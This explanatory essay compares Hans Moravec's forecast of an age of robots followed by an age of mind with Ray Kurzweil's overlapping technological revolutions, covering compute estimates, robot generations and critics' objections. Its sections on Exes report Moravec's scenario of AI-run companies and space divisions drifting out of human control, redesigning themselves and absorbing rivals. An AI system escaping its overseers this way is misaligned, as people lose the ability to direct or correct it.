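# The age of robots and the age of mind: whether they come in sequence or overlap

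## The age of robots and the age of mind

In the 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast an age of robots, in which machines take over the world's physical work, followed by an age of mind, in which matter becomes machinery for thinking. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, forecast several overlapping revolutions and expected people to merge with their machines along the way.

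The two men disagree about the order of events, and later writers have reversed Moravec's order or merged the two ages. Some of this disagreement is real, but some arises because "mind" has at least three meanings in this literature and because people seldom attach dates to an "age".

### Where the two phrases came from

The term "age of mind", for the later of the two ages, seems to be older than "age of robots". Asbahr (1992), in *Hans Moravec's Speech*, posted the text of a talk by Moravec to Usenet, an early internet discussion network, along with a note from Moravec. In the note, Moravec said he was writing a sequel to his 1988 book *Mind Children*, titled "The Age of Mind", and that Bantam would publish it in about a year if he worked a little harder.

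That title covered the whole story, including the robots. Blair had read the draft and, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, described a book about four coming generations of robots, their effect on society, the retirement of the human race and the post-biological state that follows. By the middle of 1993, Moravec had also used the other title, for an essay. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) covers much the same ground, from the clumsy machines of the day to the conversion of physical nature into thought. He uses the phrase "age of robots" in a passage on incomes, where he writes that social democracies raise the standard of the poorest as high as the economy can bear, and that this minimum would be very high in the age of robots.

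Moravec separated the two ages two years later. *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (Moravec, 1995) used "The Age of Mind" as the heading of a single late section, after one on the years from 2100 onward. Leitl (1997), in *FYI:psychoceramics*, passed on a message from Tom Easton, the book columnist of the magazine *Analog*, who had reviewed a manuscript of Moravec's book, then called "Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots", before Bantam cancelled it. A day later Leitl (1997), in *FYI*, forwarded Moravec's news that Oxford University Press had taken the book, but that his editor there found "Mind Age" too ambiguous as a title. For a while the working title was "Robot, Being".

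The idea of two ages in sequence took its familiar form in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), where chapter 5 is titled "The Age of Robots" and chapter 6 "The Age of Mind". A seventh chapter, "Mind Fire", closes the book. According to his synopsis for prospective readers, *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, chapter 5 covers arrangements under which tame superintelligences look after a retired humanity. In chapter 6, robots colonise space in a wave and then vanish into "increasingly pure thinking stuff".

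Readers could accept the prediction of an age of robots without accepting that an age of mind would follow. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, cared far more for the early stages of "the coming age of robots" than for the later, cosmic ones, and pointed out that one can expect factories to run without human workers without believing that robots will write poetry. His logic is right, since machines could do most physical work for centuries without ever turning a planet into a computer.

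### Three meanings of "mind-centred"

When people call a future mind-centred, they may be thinking of AI that works without a body. Moravec's favourite example was the chess program, which he called "pure mind" in *The Senses Have no Future* (Moravec, 1997). Such a program has no information about wooden pieces or an opponent's stare and does not simulate them. It works on a compact mathematical representation of positions and moves. In that sense, mind came first. By Moravec's account, computers were proving theorems, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers by 1965, some years before researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to them. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) still supposed that the same order was possible, with computing soon automating most informational needs and leaving construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people.

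Others mean human minds copied into machines. In the talk that Asbahr posted, Moravec called this downloading. He described replacing a failing brain bit by bit with electronic equivalents until nothing biological remains, while the person's thoughts continue. This is a poor example of a bodiless mind, because Moravec inferred that a transplanted mind would need a body, or a convincing simulation of one, to stay sane. He noted that people begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours in a sensory-deprivation tank.

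Moravec's 1993 essay places the copying of human minds in the middle of the age of robots, around 2050, when robot industries already support everyone. Anyone who converts must give up legal standing as a human and leave Earth. Moravec called these emigrants Exes, a word he also used for former companies that have drifted out of human control and redesign themselves as they please. He could have placed copying elsewhere in the sequence. Copying a brain requires neuroscience and electronics, but it does not obviously require a robot that can clean a kitchen, so another forecaster could put copied minds first.

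The remaining meaning, and the one in Moravec's chapter title, is the conversion of matter into computing machinery. He expected competition to drive this conversion. A robot on the frontier of settled space can grow by taking more territory, but one surrounded by neighbours has to get more out of the matter it already holds, and he thought that matter would be more useful for computing than for physical work. In his account, limbs and inert matter become ever smaller computing elements, until every small physical action is also a step in some calculation.

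Moravec supported this with the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on the information that a body of given mass and radius can hold. He put the limit for a human body at 10^45 bits, a human brain at under 10^15 bits, and a person together with their surroundings at 10^18. By these figures, the matter in one body could in principle hold 10^27 people and their surroundings. That capacity would make conversion worth the trouble, but the calculation does not show that anyone could build such a thing, and Moravec admitted that he could not guess the mechanism.

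In this last sense, robots or something else with hands must come first, to dig up the matter and rearrange it. Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, read the finished book as a sequence in which robots come first, followed by Exes, superminds, and finally a universe that has become one computation.

The same author puts bodiless programs before the age of robots, copied minds during it, and thinking matter after it. Two people who argue about whether "mind" comes before or after robots may therefore have the same forecast but mean different things by "mind".

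The meanings also overlap. Moravec expected a copied human to do badly in a world of computation, as clumsy in a simulated body as a deep-sea diver among dolphins. The resources needed to maintain the simulation would push such people to replace parts of their minds with more efficient ones, until they differed little from programs that never had bodies.

### Onset, dominance and end

Here, the age of robots means the period in which machines do most physical work, and the age of mind means the period in which thinking machinery dominates and physical action no longer does. Each age has three dates, which are its onset, its dominance (when it starts to outweigh its rivals) and its end. Dominance could be measured by share of economic output, energy or matter, but Moravec did not choose a measure.

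The overlap of two ages is then the earlier of their ends minus the later of their onsets:

overlap = min(end of robots, end of mind) − max(onset of robots, onset of mind)

A positive result is the length of the overlap between the two ages. Zero means that one starts just as the other ends, and a negative result gives the length of the gap between them.

In an invented example, the age of robots begins in 2040, dominates from 2060 and ends in 2110, while the age of mind begins in 2080, dominates from 2100 and ends in 2300. Subtracting the later onset (2080) from the earlier end (2110) gives an overlap of 30 years. If the age of mind began in 2130 instead, the result would be minus 20, which means a gap of 20 years between the two ages.

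The formula does not include dominance, but which age came first can depend on whether we compare when the ages began or when they became dominant. Suppose the age of mind had begun in 2030, with a modest number of thinking machines, and still did not become dominant until 2100. It would then have begun ten years before the age of robots but become dominant forty years after the age of robots did.

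The end dates are just as questionable. If machines keep doing physical work for as long as there is any to do, the age of robots does not end within the relevant period, and the overlap lasts as long as the age of mind. With the original dates, the overlap would be 220 years instead of 30.

The two ages can come in sequence within each region and still overlap across the world as a whole. For example, robots might dominate physical life in one region from 2040 until thinking machinery takes over in 2070, and in a second region from 2060 until the same change in 2090. Neither region would have any overlap, but across both regions the age of robots would run from 2040 to 2090 and the age of mind would start in 2070, so the two ages would overlap for 20 years.

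Moravec describes expanding robots as a wavefront that turns raw matter into more machinery and leaves behind it a world with "less action and more thought". Robots come before thought in any given place, but the two overlap for a long time across the cosmos as a whole. Talking to Blair, he compared the robots at the edge to frontiersmen and those in the interior to white-collar workers. The overlap ends only when the conversion to computation, which moves faster than the settlers, catches up with the frontier.

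### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is easier for machines than perceiving and moving. Moravec, Marvin Minsky, Rodney Brooks and others described it in the 1980s, but Moravec's standard example is from the early 1970s and involves the first computers with cameras and arms. Programs that only had to reason performed at roughly the level and speed of college freshmen. But robots running the best control software of the day took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a tabletop, and often failed completely, doing worse than a six-month-old child.

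The gap remained twenty years later. Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, among the hundred best players in the world, but someone had to type in the moves. Roboticists had only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving real chess pieces.

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalled disagreeing in 1978 with John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, who held that existing computers lacked only the right programs to be fully intelligent. Moravec was then trying to make a mobile robot see. Each image had a million points, and his computer took seconds just to touch every point, minutes to find a few extended patterns, and hours to match the views from two eyes, while human vision does far more in a tenth of a second.

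His explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been competing at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are very well organised for it. People don't admire these skills because everyone has them. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are rather bad at it, though they couldn't know this until they had machines to compare themselves with.

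The observation is better supported than the evolutionary explanation. In 1993 Moravec wrote only that the pattern was "not hard to rationalize in evolutionary terms". By 1995 he called the answer obvious in hindsight, although his argument had not changed. His essays also contain a simpler explanation. The reasoning programs of the time worked on small amounts of unambiguous information, whereas a camera produces large amounts of noisy data. Reasoning looked easy partly because people had already done the perceiving when they prepared that information.

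Moravec expected capable robots to arrive before thinking machines, which seems to conflict with the paradox that reasoning is the easy part. He reconciled the two by giving reasoning very little weight. AI programs had captured some aspects of rational thought, he wrote, but that was "only about one millionth of the problem". He expected such programs to keep improving alongside the robots and eventually to join them. A reader who thinks reasoning is much more than a millionth of the problem can accept all of Moravec's observations about blocks and chess pieces and still expect thinking machines to come first.

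### Four positions on the order

Moravec holds that robots come first, over four generations, and that humanlike minds grow out of them. Kurzweil holds that there are overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (by which he mainly means AI), and that humans merge with the results. A third camp expects machine minds to come first and robots to follow once AI can direct an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories build more robots and factories. The economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which the two ages arrive together, because software copies of particular human brains, which he calls ems, run the robot economy.

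## Moravec's forecast that robots come first and minds grow out of them

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) described three ways to build a thinking machine. Researchers could imitate nervous systems directly, but examining a working brain in detail takes a very long time. They could write programs that reason, but he thought this addressed only a tiny part of the problem. Or they could build robots that have to see and move, and add abilities a few at a time in roughly the order animals acquired them. He expected robotics to make the fastest progress on the hardest problems, and he held that view for the rest of the decade.

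### Repeating evolution

Evolution is an attractive guide because it has already produced intelligence, in small steps, with every animal along the way good enough to survive. Moravec concluded in 2000 that engineers could take the same route without any great theory of mind, though he allowed that theories would help. Unlike evolution, engineers can also look at living animals to see what the next stage looks like.

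Moravec thought robots had already made some progress toward minds. Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built "tortoises", each with one light sensor and two vacuum-tube amplifiers, which moved around a lighted hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in to recharge. Moravec ranked them with bacteria. In the early 1960s engineers at Johns Hopkins University built the Beast, which cruised corridors and plugged itself into wall outlets. He ranked it with a large single-celled hunter such as *Paramecium*. By 1980 the Stanford Cart could use stereoscopic vision to get through an obstacle course, taking five hours to cover 30 metres. He called its performance sluglike. His own robots of 2000 had about the computing power of a guppy.

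Moravec also compared the largest nervous systems in the fossil record with the memories of large computers. Wormlike animals had a few hundred neurons over 570 million years ago, and the first electromechanical computers had a few hundred bits of storage around 1940. Early vertebrates had perhaps 100,000 neurons 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits by 1955. He extended the comparison to the 100 billion neurons of a human and the 100 billion bits he expected in ordinary computers by about 2005. By his reckoning, computer memories grew as much in a decade as nervous systems did in a hundred million years, so engineers were repeating evolution ten million times as fast.

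Moravec's comparison of computer memory with neuron counts is weaker evidence than it looks. He admitted that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary. The size of a computer's memory also doesn't show how skilled it is. The computers of 1965 had about as many bits as a salamander has neurons, but none of them could catch a fly as a salamander can.

Moravec relied on sales to reward each small step in robot development, as survival had in evolution. His laboratory planned a basketball-sized "navigation head" that would let existing factory vehicles find their own way around. The income would lead to cheap robot vacuum cleaners, then to cleaners with arms, then to large general-purpose machines. Even the early products had to be very reliable, because customers wanted six months between mistakes and had rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs.

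Moravec had another reason to think that robots would teach engineers more than ordinary computers could. In replies to critics, he pointed out that a computer always has people around it who can look at the world and type in what they see (*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998). Its makers can therefore leave out hard parts of a problem that a robot's makers can't avoid. This argument is stronger than the animal comparisons because it doesn't depend on evolution.

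### The retina calculation

To put dates on the stages, Moravec needed to know how much computing power each would take. He worked this out from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had already written programs that do some of what it does.

Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, gives the clearest version. The retina divides an image into about a million small patches and detects an edge or a movement in each of them about ten times a second. An efficient robot-vision program needs at least 100 computer instructions for one such detection. So the retina does the work of

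1,000,000 patches × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second = 1,000 MIPS

The image-processing part of the retina weighs about 0.02 grams, and a brain of 1,500 grams is 75,000 times heavier. If the rest of the brain computes as much per gram, the whole brain needs

1,000 MIPS × 75,000 = 75 million MIPS

Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS. In his 2000 article, he wrote "almost 100 million" and called the extrapolation from retina to brain risky, but said it would have to do until something better came along.

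In 1993 Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at ten trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS, a tenth of his later estimate. He used the same figure for the retina both times. The whole increase came from counting the brain as 75,000 or more retinas instead of 10,000.

Moravec's estimate works out to about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron. That is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of assemblies of a thousand neurons rather than simulate each one. His figure therefore can't be used to estimate the computing power needed to copy a particular person's brain cell by cell.

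Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each position, so Deep Blue's chess performance was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and he counted the near-even match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction, and the 1993 estimate would have made it about a third, which could also have been called plausible.

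Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's 1998 essay, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain, because it is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to compare the two by number of neurons, of which the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He took this to mean that Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS was too low, but the ratio gives a lower figure, 1 to 10 million MIPS. He separately estimated 10 billion MIPS from the number of signals passing between groups of cortical neurons.

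Moravec replied that weight or volume is a better guide than the number of neurons, because evolution can use two small neurons as easily as one big one. He didn't think counting signals was useful either, since what matters is the final result and "not the fuss in doing it". He conceded that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too high or too low.

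These estimates run from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, but the wide range affects the forecast dates less than one would expect. Moravec believed that the computing power available at a given price was doubling every year. At that rate, a hundredfold error in the estimate shifts the forecast by less than seven years. If the doubling took two years, the shift would be about thirteen years. As long as the growth continued, he could be badly wrong about the brain's computing power and still nearly right about when computers would match it.

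### Four generations of universal robot

Moravec divided progress toward human ability into four generations of universal robot, his term for a mass-produced machine that can do almost any simple chore with the right program. The decades in the table are from 1993. He revised the computing power estimates in articles published around 2000.

| Generation | Decade | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (2000) | Animal parallel | New ability |
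|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Reptile (lizard) | Getting around, and finding and handling everyday objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Mammal (mouse) | Learning from the results of its actions |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Primate (monkey) | Simulating the world before acting in it |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 million | 100 million | Human | Reasoning |

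In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec illustrates the difference between the first three generations of robots with one that bangs its elbow while chopping beef for Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. A first-generation robot keeps banging its elbow until its owner finds it another place to work or gets the software company to fix the program. A second-generation program has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the other hand, and every collision lowers the weight on the choice that led to it. After enough collisions, the robot switches hands. A third-generation robot rehearses the recipe in a simulation of the kitchen, makes its mistakes there, and cooks the real meal correctly the first time.

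The fourth generation reasons about what it simulates. If someone tells such a robot that water is running in the bath, it adds the flow to its model of the house, predicts that the bath will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

By 2000, Moravec had pushed back the start of the sequence. He expected the first universal robots "perhaps by 2010", the end of the decade he had originally forecast for them, but still expected human-level robots by 2040. No universal robot was on sale by 2010.

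Between the earlier version and the later one, Moravec raised the computing power required for the first three generations three- to fivefold, and for the fourth more than thirtyfold. His higher estimate for the brain explains only part of this. In 1993 the fourth-generation robot had less than a third of the power he then thought a brain needed. It had only three times as much as the third generation, so reasoning seemed to require little extra computing power in a machine that could already perceive and imagine. In the later version, the fourth generation needs twenty times as much as the third.

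Moravec (1998) based the stages of his forecast on evolution, but not their dates. In *Preface*, he explained that the even spacing came from matching each animal's brain to the steady growth of computer power. Evolution took 300 million years to get from tiny insect-like ancestors to something like a lizard, then 150 million to a mouse, 70 million to a monkey and 50 million to a human. He added that his schedule was probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run.

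### How the factory's work moves into the robot

Each new ability appears first on large computers at the factory and moves into the robots about ten years later.

In Moravec's 1993 essay, first-generation robots can't learn much. Factory supercomputers with about 100,000 MIPS work out how to recognise and grasp particular things, and the robots carry fixed copies of the results. The second generation does some of this learning on board. Engineers must then choose the rewards and penalties that shape a robot's habits. Testing these in real robots would be slow, and some robots would wreck themselves or endanger the testers. So supercomputers with about 3 million MIPS simulate robots at work, using models of everyday objects learned from real robots' experience.

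Third-generation robots carry the simulator themselves. The factory machines, now at 100 million MIPS, also do the planning. An engineer could give one a goal, such as assembling a robot from a design database, and it would use a theorem prover to turn the goal into a detailed control program. The idea goes back to Shakey, a late-1960s SRI robot that planned its movements by proving theorems about them. Shakey's computer had about 0.1 MIPS and could handle only a few blocks. Fourth-generation robots do this planning for themselves and for other robots, and can accept goals as broad as "make a smarter robot".

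Moravec wrote that the onboard computers of second- and third-generation robots would be as powerful as the supercomputers supporting the previous generation. By his own figures, they would have about a third of that power. The gap is wider at the last step, when reasoning moves into the robot, because the fourth generation has 3 million MIPS on board, compared with 100 million at the factory. His later figure of 100 million MIPS for the fourth generation happens to close this gap.

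### From lost jobs to Exes

Moravec thought cheap, capable robots would displace so much labour that sharing out the remaining work would shorten the working day to almost nothing. He didn't expect service jobs to solve the problem, because service workers live on what workers in farming and manufacturing spend, and the robots replacing those workers wouldn't buy services. Money would accumulate in the robot industries while their customers ran out of it. In the extreme case, robots would fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody could buy.

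Moravec expected voters to intervene. In the early 1980s, James Albus of the National Bureau of Standards had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that own automated industries. Moravec leaned towards taxing the robot companies and paying out the money as pensions. Governments would gradually lower the retirement age to birth, which, as he told Blair, would retire "the entire human race".

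Case disagreed with Moravec about who would lose their jobs first. Moravec pictured the workforce as a triangle with a broad base of low-skilled jobs, and expected robots to enter at the bottom and push people upwards. Case replied in 2000 that computers and machine tools were taking the work of middle managers and skilled production workers, and that the jobs that remained were either too complex for machines or not worth automating. Middle managers work mostly with information, so cognitive automation was evidently under way before robots could clean a floor.

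In the 1993 essay, robot companies run industry by about 2050, and people keep the vote. Lawmakers write all corporate law into the companies' software, including a duty to act together against any company that goes rogue. The companies earn the money for their taxes by inventing things for increasingly jaded customers, which takes research on an enormous scale. Taxes make large and dangerous laboratories expensive to keep on Earth, so the companies build them in space. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could grow to almost any size using sunlight and local material.

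Some of these space divisions outlive their parent firms. They then have no customers, taxes or human voters to direct them, and the laws in their software rarely apply to anything they meet. From about 2100 they live alongside the human emigrants, who are the other kind of Ex. Moravec supposed that most Exes would keep a "constitution" of basic principles that they rarely altered, even as their designs constantly changed, and that useful constitutions would spread and bad ones would die out.

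The Exes compete with one another, and if one falls behind, a neighbour is likely to eat it and take its matter, energy and useful ideas. Moravec thought this could also happen to people who stay on Earth too long before leaving. But he expected the Exes to settle most conflicts through deals and mergers, because immortals with perfect memories have good reason to protect their reputations.

### How robots become thinking matter

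The age of robots turns into the age of mind through this competition for space. Moravec (1993), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, starts from the observation that a smaller and smaller fraction of the robots' territory will be open frontier as they expand. Suppose the robots fill a ball and only those within a certain distance of the surface can reach new territory. These outer robots occupy 27 per cent of the volume when the ball's radius is ten times that distance, and 3 per cent when it is a hundred times.

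All the other robots are surrounded by neighbours and, as Moravec told Blair, must compete with them by having more interesting ideas. Since their matter is more useful for computing than for labour, a robot that converts some of its body into computer gains an advantage, and its neighbours have to do the same. After enough rounds of this, nearly all the matter in the interior is computer.

The conversion would be worthwhile long before anyone came near the limits of physics. *Pigs in Cyberspace* cautiously assumes that storing one bit takes 100 atoms. The solar system has about 10^56 atoms, so it could hold 10^54 bits. A city of a million people, with their bodies and surroundings, takes about 10^24 bits, so the solar system could store 10^30 such cities.

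The inhabitants trade in memory and computing time, which they need to live. Some solve problems in physics or engineering, and others act as agents, bankers or artists. A few still do the equivalent of manual work, converting undeveloped parts of the universe or improving parts already running.

Moravec told Blair that the result would be clever enough to need no physical action, but then added that it would rearrange matter on a very fine scale. So in his account physical work continues, though on a very small scale. The machinery would also need power, cooling and repair, which he says little about.

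The conversion depends on the robots competing. According to notes by Marc Millis of NASA, the audience challenged this assumption at a workshop where Moravec presented the essay. Some wondered whether practically immortal beings would keep any Darwinian drive to compete. The audience also suggested that a vast collective might bog down like a bureaucracy, or that the machines might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and do nothing to the outside world.

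Moravec's 1993 account of the Exes contains a partial answer. Most of them could be lazy or content, and the process would still continue if a few ambitious ones absorbed the rest. But they could do so only if the contented ones couldn't defend themselves, and Moravec expected reputation and agreements to settle most disputes. If those agreements protect property well enough, a robot in the interior can keep its arms indefinitely.

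### Overlaps inside the sequence

Moravec's account includes thinking machines from the beginning, although his chapter titles suggest that one age follows the other. While roboticists progress from robots with lizard-level intelligence to more capable ones, a separate AI industry perfects programs that reason. In 1993 he expected these programs to be "quite superhuman" in forty years, on computers a million times as fast as those of the day. In his forecast, this industry also supplies the factory theorem provers of 2025 and the fourth-generation robots' grasp of language.

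In the passage on the years around 2050, cognitive and physical automation arrive more or less together. Smarter computers take over policy-making, law, engineering and research, while robots replace janitors, drivers and construction crews.

Moravec said that minds grow out of robots because he didn't think reasoning alone amounted to a mind. The symbols in a reasoning program mean nothing until a person interprets them, and a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it contained no information about what a bicycle was. He expected the robot's simulator to supply the missing connection between words and things. In his forecast, ordinary computer programs then borrow simulators that robots have tuned by experience, reasoning programs sometimes link themselves to robot bodies, and robot minds sometimes move into large computers for intensive thinking.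 He expected the distinction between robots and programs to fade.

At the end of Moravec's sequence, robots remain on Earth as well as at the frontier. He wanted to keep the planet as a reserve for ordinary people, where tame robots would keep serving their retired owners. The age of mind could therefore be well under way in most of the solar system while the age of robots continued on Earth.

### Whether engineers have to follow the animals

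Evolution shows that one path to intelligence exists, but not that it is the shortest or that its later stages require the earlier ones. When Włodzisław Duch, another commenter on the 1998 essay, questioned the emphasis on speed, Moravec answered that nature had revealed a route of small steps, each useful in itself. Elsewhere in the exchange, he estimated that evolution had needed no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, failures included, and thought that engineers had already retraced much of the route. These are good reasons to think that engineers can follow it, but they are not enough to support his forecast that robots come first.

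In the synopsis of *ROBOT*, Moravec compares intelligent machines to aeroplanes because both imitate something that already exists in nature. The comparison only partly supports his case, since engineers copied the wing but not the flapping.

Animals had to perceive and move first because an animal that can reason but can't find food will die. A chess program needs neither ability, because people supply its electricity and type in the moves. Moravec's observation that computers rely on people both supports and weakens his forecast. It explains why robotics forces engineers to deal with perception, but also how programs without perception can sell and improve in the meantime.

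Moravec's own plan also departs from biology. He noted that animals learn individually, while engineers can copy what one machine has learned into all the others. Much of the learning in his scheme happens on factory supercomputers, which don't handle objects themselves but need data from robots that do. This need for data is the part of the argument that still holds, because a machine that understands kitchens must get its knowledge of them from somewhere. But robots aren't the only possible source, and Moravec didn't rule out the others.

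Killheffer, in *Books*, reviewed *ROBOT* together with Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and noted that Moravec expected human-level machines in 2050 and Kurzweil in 2029. He attributed the difference largely to Moravec's insistence that such machines must also move and handle things as people do. He thought this might be "tunnel vision" after a career in robotics. Yet he found Moravec's forecast easier to believe because its steps included house cleaners, cars and factories, and he agreed that machine intelligence would have to be of practical use to become more than a curiosity. Casti (1999), in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left*, recommended both books and thought they told much the same story, so he didn't discuss whether robots or minds would come first.

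### Whether hardware brings software

Moravec's schedule assumes that programs improve as fast as computers do. His main evidence was what happened when AI researchers got faster computers after a thirty-year pause. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS. Then the power available to them began to double every year, and they started solving problems that had defeated them for decades. In 1995 an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, controlled by a 25-MIPS laptop, crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95 per cent of the time.

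Moravec also suggested that faster computers improve software by letting learning replace some of the programmers' work. When computers had 10 MIPS, programs for reading printed text used hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This explanation is a better argument than the mere fact that computing power and software improved together.

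In an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Robin Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided fields such as chess and vision because they believed a lack of computing power held those fields back. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was how much a program knows, so Hanson argued that progress in chess was a poor guide to progress elsewhere. Moravec answered that these researchers had made a giant mistake by studying only the conscious surface of thought, when most human competence is unconscious and needs vast amounts of both computing and knowledge.

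Hanson also asked whether AI would advance faster if its funders fired most researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a small model in which a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation. The workstations double in power every year, so each machine reaches 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funders keep only ten researchers and give each a supercomputer, each of the ten has that much power in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. He wrote that progress depends partly on luck, and that luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

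With that, Moravec conceded much of Hanson's point, because hardware alone can't determine the date if the number of attempts also matters. Hanson noted that the model still lacked a rule for how researchers and computers combine. Without one, and if having many researchers work at once did no harm, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day computers became cheap enough.

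Holt (1998), in *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, was willing to grant that the hardware would arrive within two decades. He thought software was the harder problem, because even trivial inferences draw on background knowledge that may extend to the whole of human culture. He also asked who would pay for a robot that can do everything a person can, when people are already available and cheap to produce. Holt had "the gravest doubts" about the four generations. Moravec's sales argument is a fairly good answer to the question about money, since a lizard-grade robot that cleans floors could pay for itself without doing everything a person can. It doesn't address the problem of background knowledge, which the simulators were supposed to hold. Moravec expected the simulators to take thousands of programmers and a great many robots to develop.

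Tech Monitor reported that the philosopher Colin McGinn, writing in the *New York Times*, faulted *ROBOT*, Kurzweil's book and a third for relying too much on the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. McGinn invoked John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person follows rules to hold a conversation without understanding a word of it. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied that a person would need about 50,000 years of such work to produce one second of intelligent conversation, and that any understanding would be in the huge volume of notes. This dispute doesn't affect whether robots or minds come first, because a robot that can do a person's job can do it whether or not it understands what it is doing.

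Moravec's changing dates gave readers some reason to doubt his forecast. Atkins (1999), in *Re*, quoted a mailing-list complaint that Moravec had put off human-level AI by ten to thirty years in the decade since *Mind Children*. The complaint is partly confused, because it compares his old dates for sufficiently powerful computers with a new date for intelligent machines. But his preface to *ROBOT* shows a similar delay. In 1988 he expected humanlike performance from ten-thousand-dollar computers in forty years. In 1998 he expected it from thousand-dollar computers in another forty, which was ten years later but at a tenth of the price.

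Moravec wrote that if he was wrong about computing power, people would one day find particular animal or human skills that robots couldn't manage even with enough power to match the whole brain. In 1999 he saw no sign that robots lacked some principle besides computing power, but they then had only the computing power of insects, so there had been little chance to find one.

Even if he was right that hardware brings software, the software would come to large stationary computers before robots. By his 1998 figures, supercomputers would be powerful enough to match a human brain within about a decade, but cheap machines would not be until the 2020s. He assumed that nobody would spend twenty million dollars to imitate one person when millions of real people were available.

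David Villa, also commenting on the essay, thought somebody might. If twenty million dollars came close to human intelligence, thirty or forty million might go past it, and that machine could help design cheaper and better ones. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions, and that hardly anyone with that kind of money thought AI was worth it. He compared AI to atomic physics before the Second World War, an oddball interest with very little support until the atomic bomb. His forecast that robots would come first therefore depended in part on a judgement about funding. If investors came to value AI as governments had come to value physics, large computers could reach human-level thought while robots were still learning household tasks such as cleaning the kitchen.

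## Kurzweil's forecast of overlapping revolutions

Ray Kurzweil relied on much the same evidence as Moravec, the growth of computing power per dollar, and Moravec was one of the experts who reviewed the science in Kurzweil's best-known book. But Kurzweil did not think minds had to grow out of robots. He expected several technologies to mature within a few years of one another, each helping the others develop, while people merged with them.

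### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that people use the best tools of each stage to build the tools of the next, so technology improves faster and faster. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. He thought biological evolution had worked in much the same way.

Each technology follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as the method nears its limits. In Kurzweil's account, progress continues because a new method takes over as the old one levels off. By 2001 computing had gone through five methods: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted how much computing speed a thousand dollars would buy on 49 machines from the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910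 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limits by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to succeed them.

In an invented example, each method makes computers a thousand times more powerful over 20 years and then stalls. If a successor is ready each time, three methods give a billionfold improvement in 60 years, or a doubling about every two years. If each successor comes 20 years late, the same improvement takes a century. So the law depends on somebody developing the next method while the old one is still improving, which is why the curves overlap. For example, engineers were still shrinking vacuum tubes when transistors arrived.

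Kurzweil also derived the growth from a small model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Together these give dW/dt = abW, so W grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil called double exponential growth.

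He thought the first assumption was conservative, because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But the result depends heavily on this assumption. If computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, each improvement takes more knowledge than the last, and with constant spending the same model predicts that computing power rises in a straight line.

Kurzweil expected critics to object that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as it did for the rabbits that overran Australia. He answered that innovation depends on better tools and human ingenuity, which don't run out the way grass does. Matter and energy do set a final limit on computing, but he put that limit a couple of centuries away.

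This answer works better for ideas than for physical things, since robots need metal, energy and space. Most of Kurzweil's measurements come from information technologies such as computing, memory, communications and DNA sequencing. For the law of accelerating returns to cover physical work, manufacturing would also have to become an information technology, and he expected nanotechnology to make it one.

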